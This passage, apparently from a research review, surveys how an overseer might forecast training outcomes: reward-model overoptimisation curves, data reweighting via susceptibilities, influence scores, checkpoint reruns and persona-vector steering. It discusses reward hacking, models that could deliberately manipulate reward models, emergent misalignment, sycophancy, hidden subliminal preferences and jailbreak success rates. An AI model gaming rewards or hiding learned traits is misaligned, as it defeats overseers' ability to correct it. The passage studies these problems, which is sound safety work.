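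The overseer also has to estimate B before she reaches the peak. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the gain equals A whatever B is. At d = 3 the true gain is 2.01. If she measures it as 2.21, a 10% error, she will conclude that B is 0.24 and train far too long. At d = 10 the predicted gain is 3.09 if B = 0.30 and 4.47 if B = 0.24. Even a rough measurement would distinguish these, but by then she has almost reached the peak.

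Early data may not be enough to identify the right formula either. A best-of-n curve with A = 1.165 and B = 0.165 also passes through the true gains at d = 1 and d = 3, and between those points it stays within 0.09 of the other curve. But it peaks at d = 3.5 instead of d = 10.3. If she wrongly relies on this curve, she stops at 3.5 and gets a gain of 2.20 out of a possible 3.09. If this curve is correct and she relies on the other one, she trains on to 10.3 and ends 5.5 below the starting model.

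Researchers have run into this ambiguity with real data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula with the logarithm fitted well with re-estimated coefficients, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

### Tests on newer reward models

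The 2022 experiments left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose an answer in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is on average at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who learns only from those comparisons can't expect a larger gain. A separate argument limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations when the KL divergence is K, and the smaller limit applies.

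If all the compared answers are relevant to the question, the limits cross at about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and about 13 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data justifies less than twice as much optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain followed the square root of log M with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The rule predicts how high the peak is and roughly how much optimisation the data can support. It doesn't predict how fast quality falls after the peak, which an overseer needs to know to judge how much harm overshooting would do. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and left human preferences and actual training for later work.

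Reward models that reason before giving a verdict are harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. On stories written by people, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges produced the better writer, by the gold model's ratings, in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

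Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well. If that were generally true, an overseer could estimate the curve from a simple accuracy test. The story-writing results count against it, as does *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce quite different results. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

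The best stopping point also changed with the writer's size when Raychev and colleagues used a reasoning judge. The two smallest writers peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the next at around step 320, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, at around step 130. In 2022, language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters had peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but steps and KL divergence are different measures, so the findings don't strictly conflict. Still, a developer who found the best number of steps on one of the smallest writers and used it for the largest would have trained about three times too long.

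### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers, train a new reward model and continue training the model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case by assuming that A and B stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each gains (d/k)(A − B log(d/k)), and the total is d(A − B log d + B log k).

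The best total distance and the peak gain are then both k times their values for one round. With A = 1 and B = 0.3, four rounds would gain 12.4 instead of 3.09, and a hundred rounds would gain 309. Gao and colleagues note that this result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level of roughly zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats.

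By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The curve had therefore changed between rounds, contrary to the assumption of constant coefficients. Wolf and colleagues did not refit A and B, however. For most methods, the improvement flattened after three rounds.

The best results came from pooling all the comparisons so far and restarting the language model from its original state each round. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, but this version did worst. The language model over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover in the third and fourth, when its average gold score stayed at or below zero. The test was harsh because every round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps instead of stopping at the peak.

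Wolf and colleagues also connect their experiment to performative prediction, with the reward model as the predictor and the language model's answers as the data it changes. They note that retraining is not guaranteed to converge here, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different language model.

### Paying for the true score

Outside a synthetic experiment there is no gold model, so the overseer has to buy new human judgements to fit the curve. If people prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's about 60% of the time, measuring that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,400 comparisons. Measuring ten points along the curve this precisely would take 24,000.

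If she already has 90,000 comparisons, as in the 2022 experiments, and the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, using those 24,000 comparisons to train a better reward model instead would raise the peak by only about 1%. In the stopping example, underestimating B by a fifth eliminated more than 60% of the gain. Once the reward model has a reasonable amount of data, measuring where to stop looks like the better use of the money.

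Replacing people with a gold model saves this cost but adds the gold model's own mistakes. For the riddle about the sponge, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer. In one of the story-writing runs that Raychev and colleagues rated highly, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When they asked a different language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of judge, those trained on verdicts alone won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to show which kind was better.

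A single quality score can also hide the behaviour that matters most. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose success at a task rose under training while one kind of failure became more common. An overseer who waited for overall quality to fall would have seen no reason to stop training. To detect such problems, she would need to fit a separate curve for each serious failure, which would take more judgements.

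True scores are easy to get when a program can check the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows in best-of-n sampling. In the paper, lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers, where the reward model is least reliable, keeps accuracy improving over the range tested. This changes the reward, so there is less of a peak to forecast.

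An overseer can also do without a forecast by testing saved copies of the model during training and going back to the best one. *EvalStop* (2026) automates part of this by stopping a run when its scores on separate tests show over-optimisation. In simulation, 98% of its alarms were correct, but it has not yet been tested on real training runs. A fitted curve is more useful when developers are deciding, before training starts, how large a reward model to build, or when going past the peak even briefly would be dangerous.

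The curve is also reliable only if the system stays much the same. Gao and colleagues warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the trends may not hold for systems that can. Measurements from before a system gained that ability would give the overseer little idea of how far she could safely train it afterwards.

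## Choosing training data from measured sensitivities

The curves for reward over-optimisation had one adjustable setting, the amount of training. An overseer choosing training data has a setting for every example, since she can drop, repeat or reweight it. Testing 200,000 examples one at a time would take 200,000 training runs. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) propose estimating each example's effect from already trained networks, then calculating which change to the data would produce a desired change inside the next network.

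They target the network's internals because two networks can give the same answers to every training example but work differently, and so may disagree on new inputs. Most of their mathematics comes from *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

### Measuring a slope without retraining

A *susceptibility* is the rate at which some quantity inside a network changes as the training data shift slightly towards a particular kind of example. Suppose a network has a single weight, w. Its loss, the error that training reduces, is (w − 1)²/2 on the original data and 2(w − 3)² on a new kind of example. If a share h of the training data is new, the average loss is lowest at w = (1 + 11h)/(1 + 3h). This formula, the response map, has a slope of 8 at h = 0, so the first percentage point of new data should raise w by about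 0.08.

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed how to estimate such a slope without training on new data. They use a *posterior*, a probability distribution over weights that favours those with a low loss on the original data. To sample from it, a program makes small random changes to the trained weights, mostly staying where that loss is low. For each altered copy, it records the quantity of interest and how much higher the copy's loss is on the new example than on average. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two numbers. In the one-weight network, copies with a higher w have a lower loss on the new examples, so the covariance is negative and the susceptibility is positive. Up to a known constant, it is exactly 8.

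The overseer estimates sensitivities from random changes to the weights, so it doesn't vary the training signal while estimating. These changes replace the excitation (deliberate variation of the input) that a control engineer would need, but only if training moves the weights as the posterior predicts.

The slope is also exact only for an infinitesimal shift in the data:

| Share of new data | Weight predicted from the slope | Weight after training |
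|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 2.60 |

The last prediction is impossible, because even training on only new data would raise w to just 3. An overseer who wants w to be 2 would calculate that 12.5% of the data should be new, but w would come out at 1.73. If she measured the slope again on the retrained network and corrected the share, w would be 1.97, and a third attempt would bring it within 0.001 of 2. Wang and Murfet hope to adjust the data repeatedly during training, but in their experiments they set it once, at the start.

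### Calculating the change in the data

A real network has many internal quantities and many kinds of training example. Let μ be the list of quantities, h the list of data weights, and χ the matrix of susceptibilities, with one row for each quantity and one column for each kind of example. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh.

The overseer picks a target for dμ and needs to find dh. Wang and Murfet's solution is

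dh = χ† dμ_target,

where χ† is the *Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse* of χ. It gives the data change that comes closest to the target. If several changes come equally close, it gives the smallest, as measured by the sum of squares.

For example, suppose quantities A and B each rise by 1 for every unit of one kind of data and by 2 for every unit of another kind. To raise both quantities by 1, the overseer could add one unit of the first kind. The pseudo-inverse instead gives 0.2 units of the first kind and 0.4 of the second, which is a smaller change overall. But she can't raise A and leave B alone, because all the available data move them together. For that target, the pseudo-inverse gives a change that raises both by 0.5. If she wants A to rise by 1 and B to fall by 1, the pseudo-inverse gives no change at all. Better estimates of the susceptibilities wouldn't make either target reachable.

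Other targets are reachable but respond only weakly to the data. Suppose A rises by 2 for each unit of one kind of data, while B rises by only 0.1 for each unit of another. Raising A by 1 takes half a unit, but raising B by 1 takes ten. The same error in the estimated slope also matters more for B. If the overseer underestimates both slopes by 0.05 and uses those estimates to decide how much data to add, A rises by 1.03 instead of 1, while B rises by 2. A target that responds weakly therefore needs a very precise estimate of the slope. It also needs a large change in the data, which takes the overseer away from the region where that estimate is accurate.

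χ breaks down into *modes*, each of which pairs a pattern in the data with a pattern of internal changes and has a strength σ. The pseudo-inverse divides the desired change in each mode by its σ. In the small language model that Wang and Murfet used, the first pattern accounted for 95.75% of the variance in the susceptibilities, the second for 2.24% and the fifth for 0.24%. Variance is proportional to the square of σ, so producing the same size of internal change would take roughly 6.5 times as much change in the data for the second pattern as for the first, and 20 times as much for the fifth.

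### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

The first experiment targeted the second pattern. The language model had 3 million parameters and 16 *attention heads*, components that determine which earlier parts of a text the model uses to predict what comes next. During training, some of these heads form an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" appears in a text and "the" appears again later, the circuit makes "cat" more likely. Baker and colleagues had found that the second pattern separates this circuit from the rest of the network, and that repeated sequences have strongly negative scores on that pattern.

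Because the target matches a single mode, the equation reduces to reweighting each token (a word or piece of a word) according to its score. Wang and Murfet trained four new networks under each of four weightings. The tokens with the most negative scores counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, depending on the weighting. Tokens with positive scores always kept their normal weight, and those with less negative scores had weights on a sliding scale between the two.

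At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With normal weights, a network typically had one induction head and sometimes two. At weights of 2 and 4, the circuit formed sooner and became stronger, and networks trained at a weight of 4 often had three induction heads.

The response model predicted the direction of the change correctly each time, but it would have done much worse at predicting the size. Lowering the weight from its normal value of 1 to 0 reduced the heads' susceptibility to repeated sequences to about a tenth of normal. If the relation were linear, raising the weight to 2 would increase susceptibility by about 90%, and raising it to 4 would increase it by about 270%. The final values at those weights were only slightly higher than normal. Wang and Murfet predicted only the direction, but an overseer who needed a circuit of a particular strength would also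 have to predict the size.

Suppressing the repeated sequences also had side effects. It changed how the heads responded to numbers and word endings, and of the four weightings it gave the highest loss on ordinary text, which is unsurprising because repetition is common and useful to predict.

This isn't a very demanding test of the method, since anyone who knew what the circuit does could have guessed that removing repeated sequences would suppress it. None of the four weightings selected tokens by a simple search for repeated pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the susceptibilities added over such a search. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the network, enough to train it with about 500 different weightings and compare the results directly.

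Wang and Murfet expect measurement to need less compute relative to training as networks grow, because training compute grows with the square of the network's size, while the compute for measuring a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to size. However, larger networks also train on more examples. If the overseer wants a measured weight for each one, measurement compute also grows with the square of the network's size, and the ratio stays about the same. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second network to predict the susceptibilities, which would avoid most of the measurement.

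### Two rules that fit the same data

The second experiment better models a worry about AI training, that a system will learn a rule that fits all the examples but isn't the one its developers wanted. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested, like `(()())`. The training data left out every sequence that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in a wrong order, such as `))((`. A network could therefore classify all the training data correctly using either *Nested*, a rule that checks the order of the brackets, or *Equal-Count*, a rule that only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match.

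The omitted sequences are an out-of-distribution test of which rule a network has learned. Networks that learned Nested reject them and have an accuracy near 1, while networks that learned Equal-Count accept them and have an accuracy near 0. With the original training data, most networks learned Equal-Count.

To influence the choice, Wang and Murfet targeted the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), a measure of how tightly a solution constrains the weights near it. The nearby weights whose loss is within a small tolerance of the solution's own loss fill some volume. Halving the tolerance shrinks that volume, and the LLC is the number of times the volume halves, in the limit of very small tolerances. For a single weight with loss w², the range of acceptable weights shrinks by a factor of √2, which is half a halving, so the LLC is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the bottom of the curve is flatter and the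 LLC is 1/4.

If two solutions have the same loss on n examples and one has an LLC lower by Δ, the posterior favours that one by odds of roughly n^Δ to 1. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 450 to 1. This advantage matters only when the losses are almost equal, because an average loss just 0.00003 lower for the other solution would cancel it. Both bracket rules fit the training data perfectly, so an overseer who wants Nested can try to raise the LLC of Equal-Count or lower that of Nested.

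The matrix χ now has one row for each of the two rules and one column for each training sequence. If the rows are uncorrelated and equally large, the equation gives each sequence a weight proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities. Sequences that raise the LLC of Equal-Count more than that of Nested get extra weight.

If the rows are correlated, reaching the same target takes a larger change in the data. For rows of equal size with a correlation of 0.9, the formula multiplies the weights by ten. An overseer trying to separate honest behaviour from behaviour that only looks honest in training might have this problem, because nearly the same data could support both.

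Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training sequences in 30 existing networks. They then compared the three networks that did best on the out-of-distribution tests with the three that did worst. The sequences that most favoured each rule had recognisable features:

- "Almost nested" sequences, such as `(())))`, are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The susceptibilities suggested that these would raise the LLC of Nested.
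- "Almost equal" sequences, such as `))()()`, have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. These were supposed to raise the LLC of Equal-Count.

The researchers wrote programs to generate more sequences of each type and built two modified training sets, so the final weights didn't come directly from the equation. For the second type, some of the most extreme sequences were correctly nested and had no clear pattern, so they used incorrect sequences that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. The experiment therefore tests their interpretation of the sequences as well as the susceptibilities.

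They trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

All 100 networks in the second row learned Equal-Count. In the third row, more networks than before learned Nested, though many still didn't. Wang and Murfet attribute the stronger effect in the second row to the rarity of the added sequences. A random batch of 100,000 sequences contains about 500 that are "almost nested" and about 3,700 that are "almost equal", so adding the rarer type makes a bigger difference. An overseer who wanted the networks to learn Nested would have found it easier to prevent this than to bring it about.

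### The right result by the wrong route

Before retraining, Wang and Murfet also measured the LLC of 15 existing networks on each dataset. This let them check whether the added sequences worked as the response model predicted.

The "almost nested" sequences raised the LLC substantially in networks that used Nested and hardly changed it in those that used Equal-Count, as predicted. The "almost equal" sequences were predicted to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but the LLC fell in both kinds of network, and much further in those using Nested. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in the intended direction, so Nested became more common. Wang and Murfet suggest that the mismatch may reflect the limits of a linear approximation, since they had made large changes to the data. To build the "almost equal" dataset, they removed 67,100 of the 100,000 incorrect sequences, which is about as far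 from an infinitesimal shift as the half-new data in the one-weight example.

The method's formal target included lowering the LLC of Nested, and the researchers selected data using the difference between the two susceptibilities. The prediction about that difference was right. But as with the self-tuning regulators, hitting the target is weak evidence that the response model was right. The final accuracies alone would have seemed to confirm the predictions for both datasets.

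The error could matter as soon as the overseer used the same model for another decision. Suppose a third rule also fits the data, and the new sequences don't affect its LLC. The values below are invented:

| | Equal-Count | Nested | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC on the original data | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Predicted LLC with the new sequences | 11 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Actual LLC with the new sequences | 8 | 7 | 9.5 |

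Since the posterior favours the lowest LLC, the overseer would expect the new data to produce the third rule and so reject them, although they would actually have produced Nested. She could catch this mistake by measuring the LLC of existing networks on the new data, without retraining them. This seems a sensible routine check for any response model that predicts intermediate quantities.

### From trained networks to new ones

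Even when the changes are small, the predictions can fail if ordinary training doesn't find the solutions that the posterior favours. The argument about the LLC assumes that it does. Wang and Murfet cite some theory and evidence for this assumption and count their own results in its favour, but they call it a hypothesis. Training follows a single path from a random starting point and may settle on the first solution that fits well, even if another solution has a lower LLC.

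Baker and colleagues sample only around one trained network, because sampling the whole posterior of a neural network is computationally infeasible. These samples can show how a solution would shift as the data change, but not that training would find a completely different one. In the bracket task, the researchers avoided this limitation by measuring networks that already used each rule.

The overseer therefore needs an example of the outcome she wants, and has to recognise it, before she can steer training towards it. Wang and Murfet changed the training data using only sequences that both rules classify identically, but they sorted the networks by their accuracy on the omitted sequences. An overseer who had that test could add some of those sequences to the training data instead. The method would be most useful where she could identify a few good networks by laborious examination but couldn't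 produce enough examples to train on directly.

Some evidence suggests that susceptibilities carry over between networks. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter model and found that the groups stayed coherent when measured in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It left choosing training data with these measurements to future work. Even if the patterns carry over, a desired change inside the network may not affect behaviour as expected. Wang and Murfet say the link between internal changes and behaviour needs further study.

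### Influence scores under test

Researchers have tested a closely related measure, the *influence function*, on larger language models. It estimates how slightly increasing the weight of one training example would change an output of the trained network, such as the probability it gives to a set of desired answers. Like a susceptibility, it is a slope calculated at one trained network.

Retraining experiments suggest that influence scores are informative but don't measure the full effect of changing the data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data. On average, high-scoring examples were relevant to the output in question, but they didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its scores by training 270 models with different groups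 of data removed, and warns that even this check doesn't mean the scores predict the size of an effect. One problem is redundancy. If fifty sentences teach the same thing, removing any one of them may change nothing, so all fifty can have low scores even though removing the whole group would matter.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ran the most direct test for a two-stage scheme. They studied whether four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters would decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used 300 such questions to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence, then selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. According to the scores, upweighting the "helpful" examples would make the model decline more often, and upweighting the "harmful" ones would make it decline less often.

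They then doubled the weight of the selected examples, or deleted them, and retrained each model with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and unstable. Some went in the wrong direction, and they were not reliably stronger than the effects of changing randomly chosen examples. They also tried other weights and selections of 800 and 3,200 examples, but found no consistent relation between the size of the change and the effect.

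Luo and colleagues next kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with stock responses that declined to answer. This time the models changed as intended. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
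| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Rewriting the selected examples worked better than rewriting random ones in every model, and rewriting more of them generally had a larger effect. The scores therefore identified useful examples to change, but they failed to predict what would happen if the original answers counted for more or less. Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting changes what an example teaches, so its success doesn't confirm the predicted slopes. For an overseer, influence scores look more useful for finding candidate examples than as a response model.

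The researchers also used a ranking from the smallest model to choose examples to rewrite for the other three models. This generally beat random selection, although the size of the effect varied. An overseer might therefore save money by computing the ranking on a small model, but she would still have to watch for side effects. When Luo and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals of dangerous requests by rewriting "helpful" examples, the score on a test for excessive refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

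Rosser and Lee (2026) also had disappointing results from deleting data, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They used several attribution methods to find fine-tuning examples that seemed responsible for traits such as heavy use of bold text or a liberal political lean, but removing those examples often had very little effect. A reader reported in a reply that removing the bold formatting from the right data did help in a quick replication, so the result for that trait may depend on the details.

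Reweighting did work in Wang and Murfet's language model, and it's not clear why the results differ. They trained a tiny network from scratch and could suppress a pattern wherever it occurred. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned a great deal, and changed only 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, so the models may have learned much the same behaviour from the remaining data. If redundancy is the explanation, the overseer needs to estimate the effects of whole groups of examples, since adding up individual slopes won't account for the overlap between them.

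### Rerunning training from a checkpoint

Developers can measure the effect of a data change directly if they have saved enough of the original training run. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and the saved state of the optimiser, the program that updates the weights. They edit some of the documents that came next, repeat that stretch of training with everything else in the same order, and compare the result with a rerun on the original documents.

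A rerun needs no assumption about linearity or posteriors. It measures how one change to the data affects one stage of training, including any interactions between the edited documents. To predict the effect of a different change, the overseer needs another rerun or a response model fitted to several reruns.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the idea that language models learn a fact, such as the capital of France, from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France". They chose facts that models with 1 and 7 billion parameters had just learned, replaced the documents from the preceding stretch of training that mentioned both terms, and trained again. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. It fell to about that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, 17% to 44% of the data. Accuracy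 on other facts hardly changed in either case.

The rerun shows that the smaller edit wasn't enough, although an overseer who relied on the obvious explanation would have expected it to be. The rerun doesn't show why, but the models may have learned from earlier documents or combined information from several.

Nadkarni and colleagues also found that repeated runs gave different results even with the same starting point, data and data order. They attribute this to noise from spreading the computation over many processors, so they repeated each condition three or five times. In most of their tests on science and general-knowledge questions, the standard deviation between runs was about 1 to 5 percentage points.

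Because of this noise, the small changes that the linear theory requires are the hardest to check. If the standard deviation is 2 points and a data change raises accuracy by 1 point, the overseer needs about 32 runs with the change and 32 without it to put the effect two standard errors from zero. A 10-point effect would show up in a single pair of runs, but a data change big enough to cause it may be too big for the slope to predict its effect.

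The reruns were short (500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one), so they don't show whether an effect lasts. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting "helpful" examples often caused a large early shift that later faded, while the effect of rewriting "harmful" ones could build slowly and keep growing. An overseer who compared the two kinds of rewriting after a short rerun could easily choose the one with the smaller final effect.

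## Predicting the effect of fine-tuning from a model's activations

Even a short rerun involves training the model, so an overseer with fifty candidate datasets might want to rule most of them out first. Some researchers try to forecast a dataset's effect from the model's *activations*, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each token, a language model carries a long list of these numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own results to them. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*.

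*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset, which changes the model's weights. *Steering* changes the model's activations without changing its weights, by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the residual stream while the model writes its answer. If fine-tuning on a dataset had roughly the same effect as steering with some vector, the overseer could steer the original model with that vector and use its answers to predict how fine-tuning would change its behaviour.

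### A direction for each trait

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to extract one. A researcher writes one instruction that asks for the trait and another that forbids it, then has the model respond to the same prompts under each. A second language model grades the responses, and the researcher discards any that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. She averages the activations over the remaining responses for each instruction, then subtracts the second instruction's average from the first's. Whatever the two sets of responses share, such as the topics of the prompts, mostly cancels out, and the difference points towards the trait.

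*Projecting* an answer's activations onto the vector measures how far they lie in the direction of the trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers in a dataset lie 5 units along the sycophancy direction on average, while the model's own answers to the same questions lie 2 units along it. The difference of 3 is a rough measure of how strongly the dataset would push the model towards sycophancy. To forecast the change, the overseer also needs to know how much more sycophantic a model becomes for each unit of difference, which she can learn only from earlier fine-tunes.

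Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, describe two uses of persona vectors in fine-tuning. An overseer can screen the training data by a projection difference or steer the model while it trains. As with influence scores, redundancy in the data may limit what screening can do.

When steering during training, the overseer steers *towards* the trait she doesn't want. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the model's answers more like those in the dataset. If the added vector already makes the answers more sycophantic, fine-tuning has less reason to change the weights in that direction, and the overseer removes the vector when training ends. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds the vector at one layer, for every token, throughout fine-tuning. In that paper, a strength of 5 worked better than a strength of 1.

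Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also leaves safety alone. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or *hallucination*, the invention of facts, and steered at strengths from 0 to 3. Within each series, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points. Steering with the hallucination vector, however, had a much larger effect on harmful requests than on hallucination:

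| Model | Hallucination score, steered | Successful attacks, unsteered | Successful attacks, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Without steering, fine-tuning had raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The side effect on attacks was welcome here, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may have undone damage to the models' refusals caused by the hallucination data. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% on another. Each figure comes from a single run, but the hallucination results are too large and consistent to dismiss. An overseer who forecast only the target trait and then checked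 MMLU would have missed these side effects.

Steering a model away from a trait during training can strengthen the trait. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from a direction associated with general misalignment. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from about 24% to about 50%, and steering with random vectors had no such effect. This fits the reasoning behind steering towards the trait, since training would have to push the weights further towards the trait to make up for the steering. Drake and Eberstadt think the type of data explains the result, because removing the direction helps when the harm in the examples is hidden, as in insecure code, and backfires when it is overt.

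Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed the component of the activations along a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning. The weights could not compensate for this, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

### Adding a dataset's average activation

A persona vector covers one trait that the overseer has named in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, take the vector from the training data instead. They call the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training Data2Behavior, and their method has three steps:

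1. Run every training example through the original model and record the activations at its last token.
2. Average these over the dataset to get a vector h for each layer.
3. Ask the original model test questions while replacing its activations a with a + αh, where α is a strength that the researchers choose.

The rate at which the steered model shows a behaviour is the forecast for the fine-tuned model.

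The researchers tested this on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. For one dataset, a model instructed to love pandas answered requests such as extending a list of numbers. People and language models filtered out anything that seemed related to the preference. Other datasets carried hidden preferences for Ronald Reagan, New York and the UK. GPT-4o found no sign of these preferences, even after the researchers told it that they might be present.

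The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset and asked for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table gives the share of answers that named the target:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The predictions, which Wang and colleagues describe as reliable, got the direction right for three of four targets, better than GPT-4o did by reading the data. They are barely useful for forecasting the size of the change. They miss by 40.5 percentage points on average, compared with 46 for an overseer who assumed that training would change nothing. They also forecast rises of about 12 points for both pandas and Reagan, when the real rise for Reagan was more than five times as large. The forecast for Qwen2.5-32B was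 similarly low, at 23.2% for pandas when the actual result was 63.4%.

### The choice of strength

A larger steering strength α would not have fixed the Reagan forecast. In a test with up to 256 examples, the steered model named Reagan in 15% to 19% of answers at a strength of 1 and 18% to 21% at a strength of 2. At 3 the rate dropped sharply, because strong steering makes the model produce repetitive nonsense. The forecast is therefore limited by how strongly the model can be steered before its output breaks down, which has little to do with how much training can change its behaviour.

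Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and took "the best result" as the prediction. According to their appendix, they chose the strength that brought out the trait most while the model stayed coherent. If they had instead chosen it by the outcome after training, the numbers wouldn't be forecasts. The safety results below fit the appendix's rule, because a strength of 1 would have come closer to two of the outcomes than the reported strength of 2 did.

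Even under this rule, the method can't predict that a rate will fall. The range of strengths includes 0, which gives the model's starting rate, so the highest rate in the range is never below it. The researchers also treated any predicted change below a preset threshold as zero, so each forecast is either a rise or no detectable effect. The method therefore couldn't have predicted New York's fall from 75.8% to 3.4% from any dataset.

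The fall probably had little to do with the hidden preference. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, the model named New York in only 0.8% of answers, so the New York data left the rate slightly higher than ordinary data did. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that preferences shift during fine-tuning on neutral data, and that those that start high fluctuate most. But its steepest estimate would add only about 6 points to the standard deviation for a preference that starts at 75.8%, which doesn't explain a fall of more than 70 points.

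The paper recommends comparing every biased fine-tune with a neutral one. An overseer could also run one neutral fine-tune to see what training changes regardless of the dataset, then add that change to her forecast for each candidate.

### Secure and insecure code

Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The rate before training was 40.75%.

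| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | 100 | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 100 | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 6,000 | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 6,000 | 44.85% | 45.40% |

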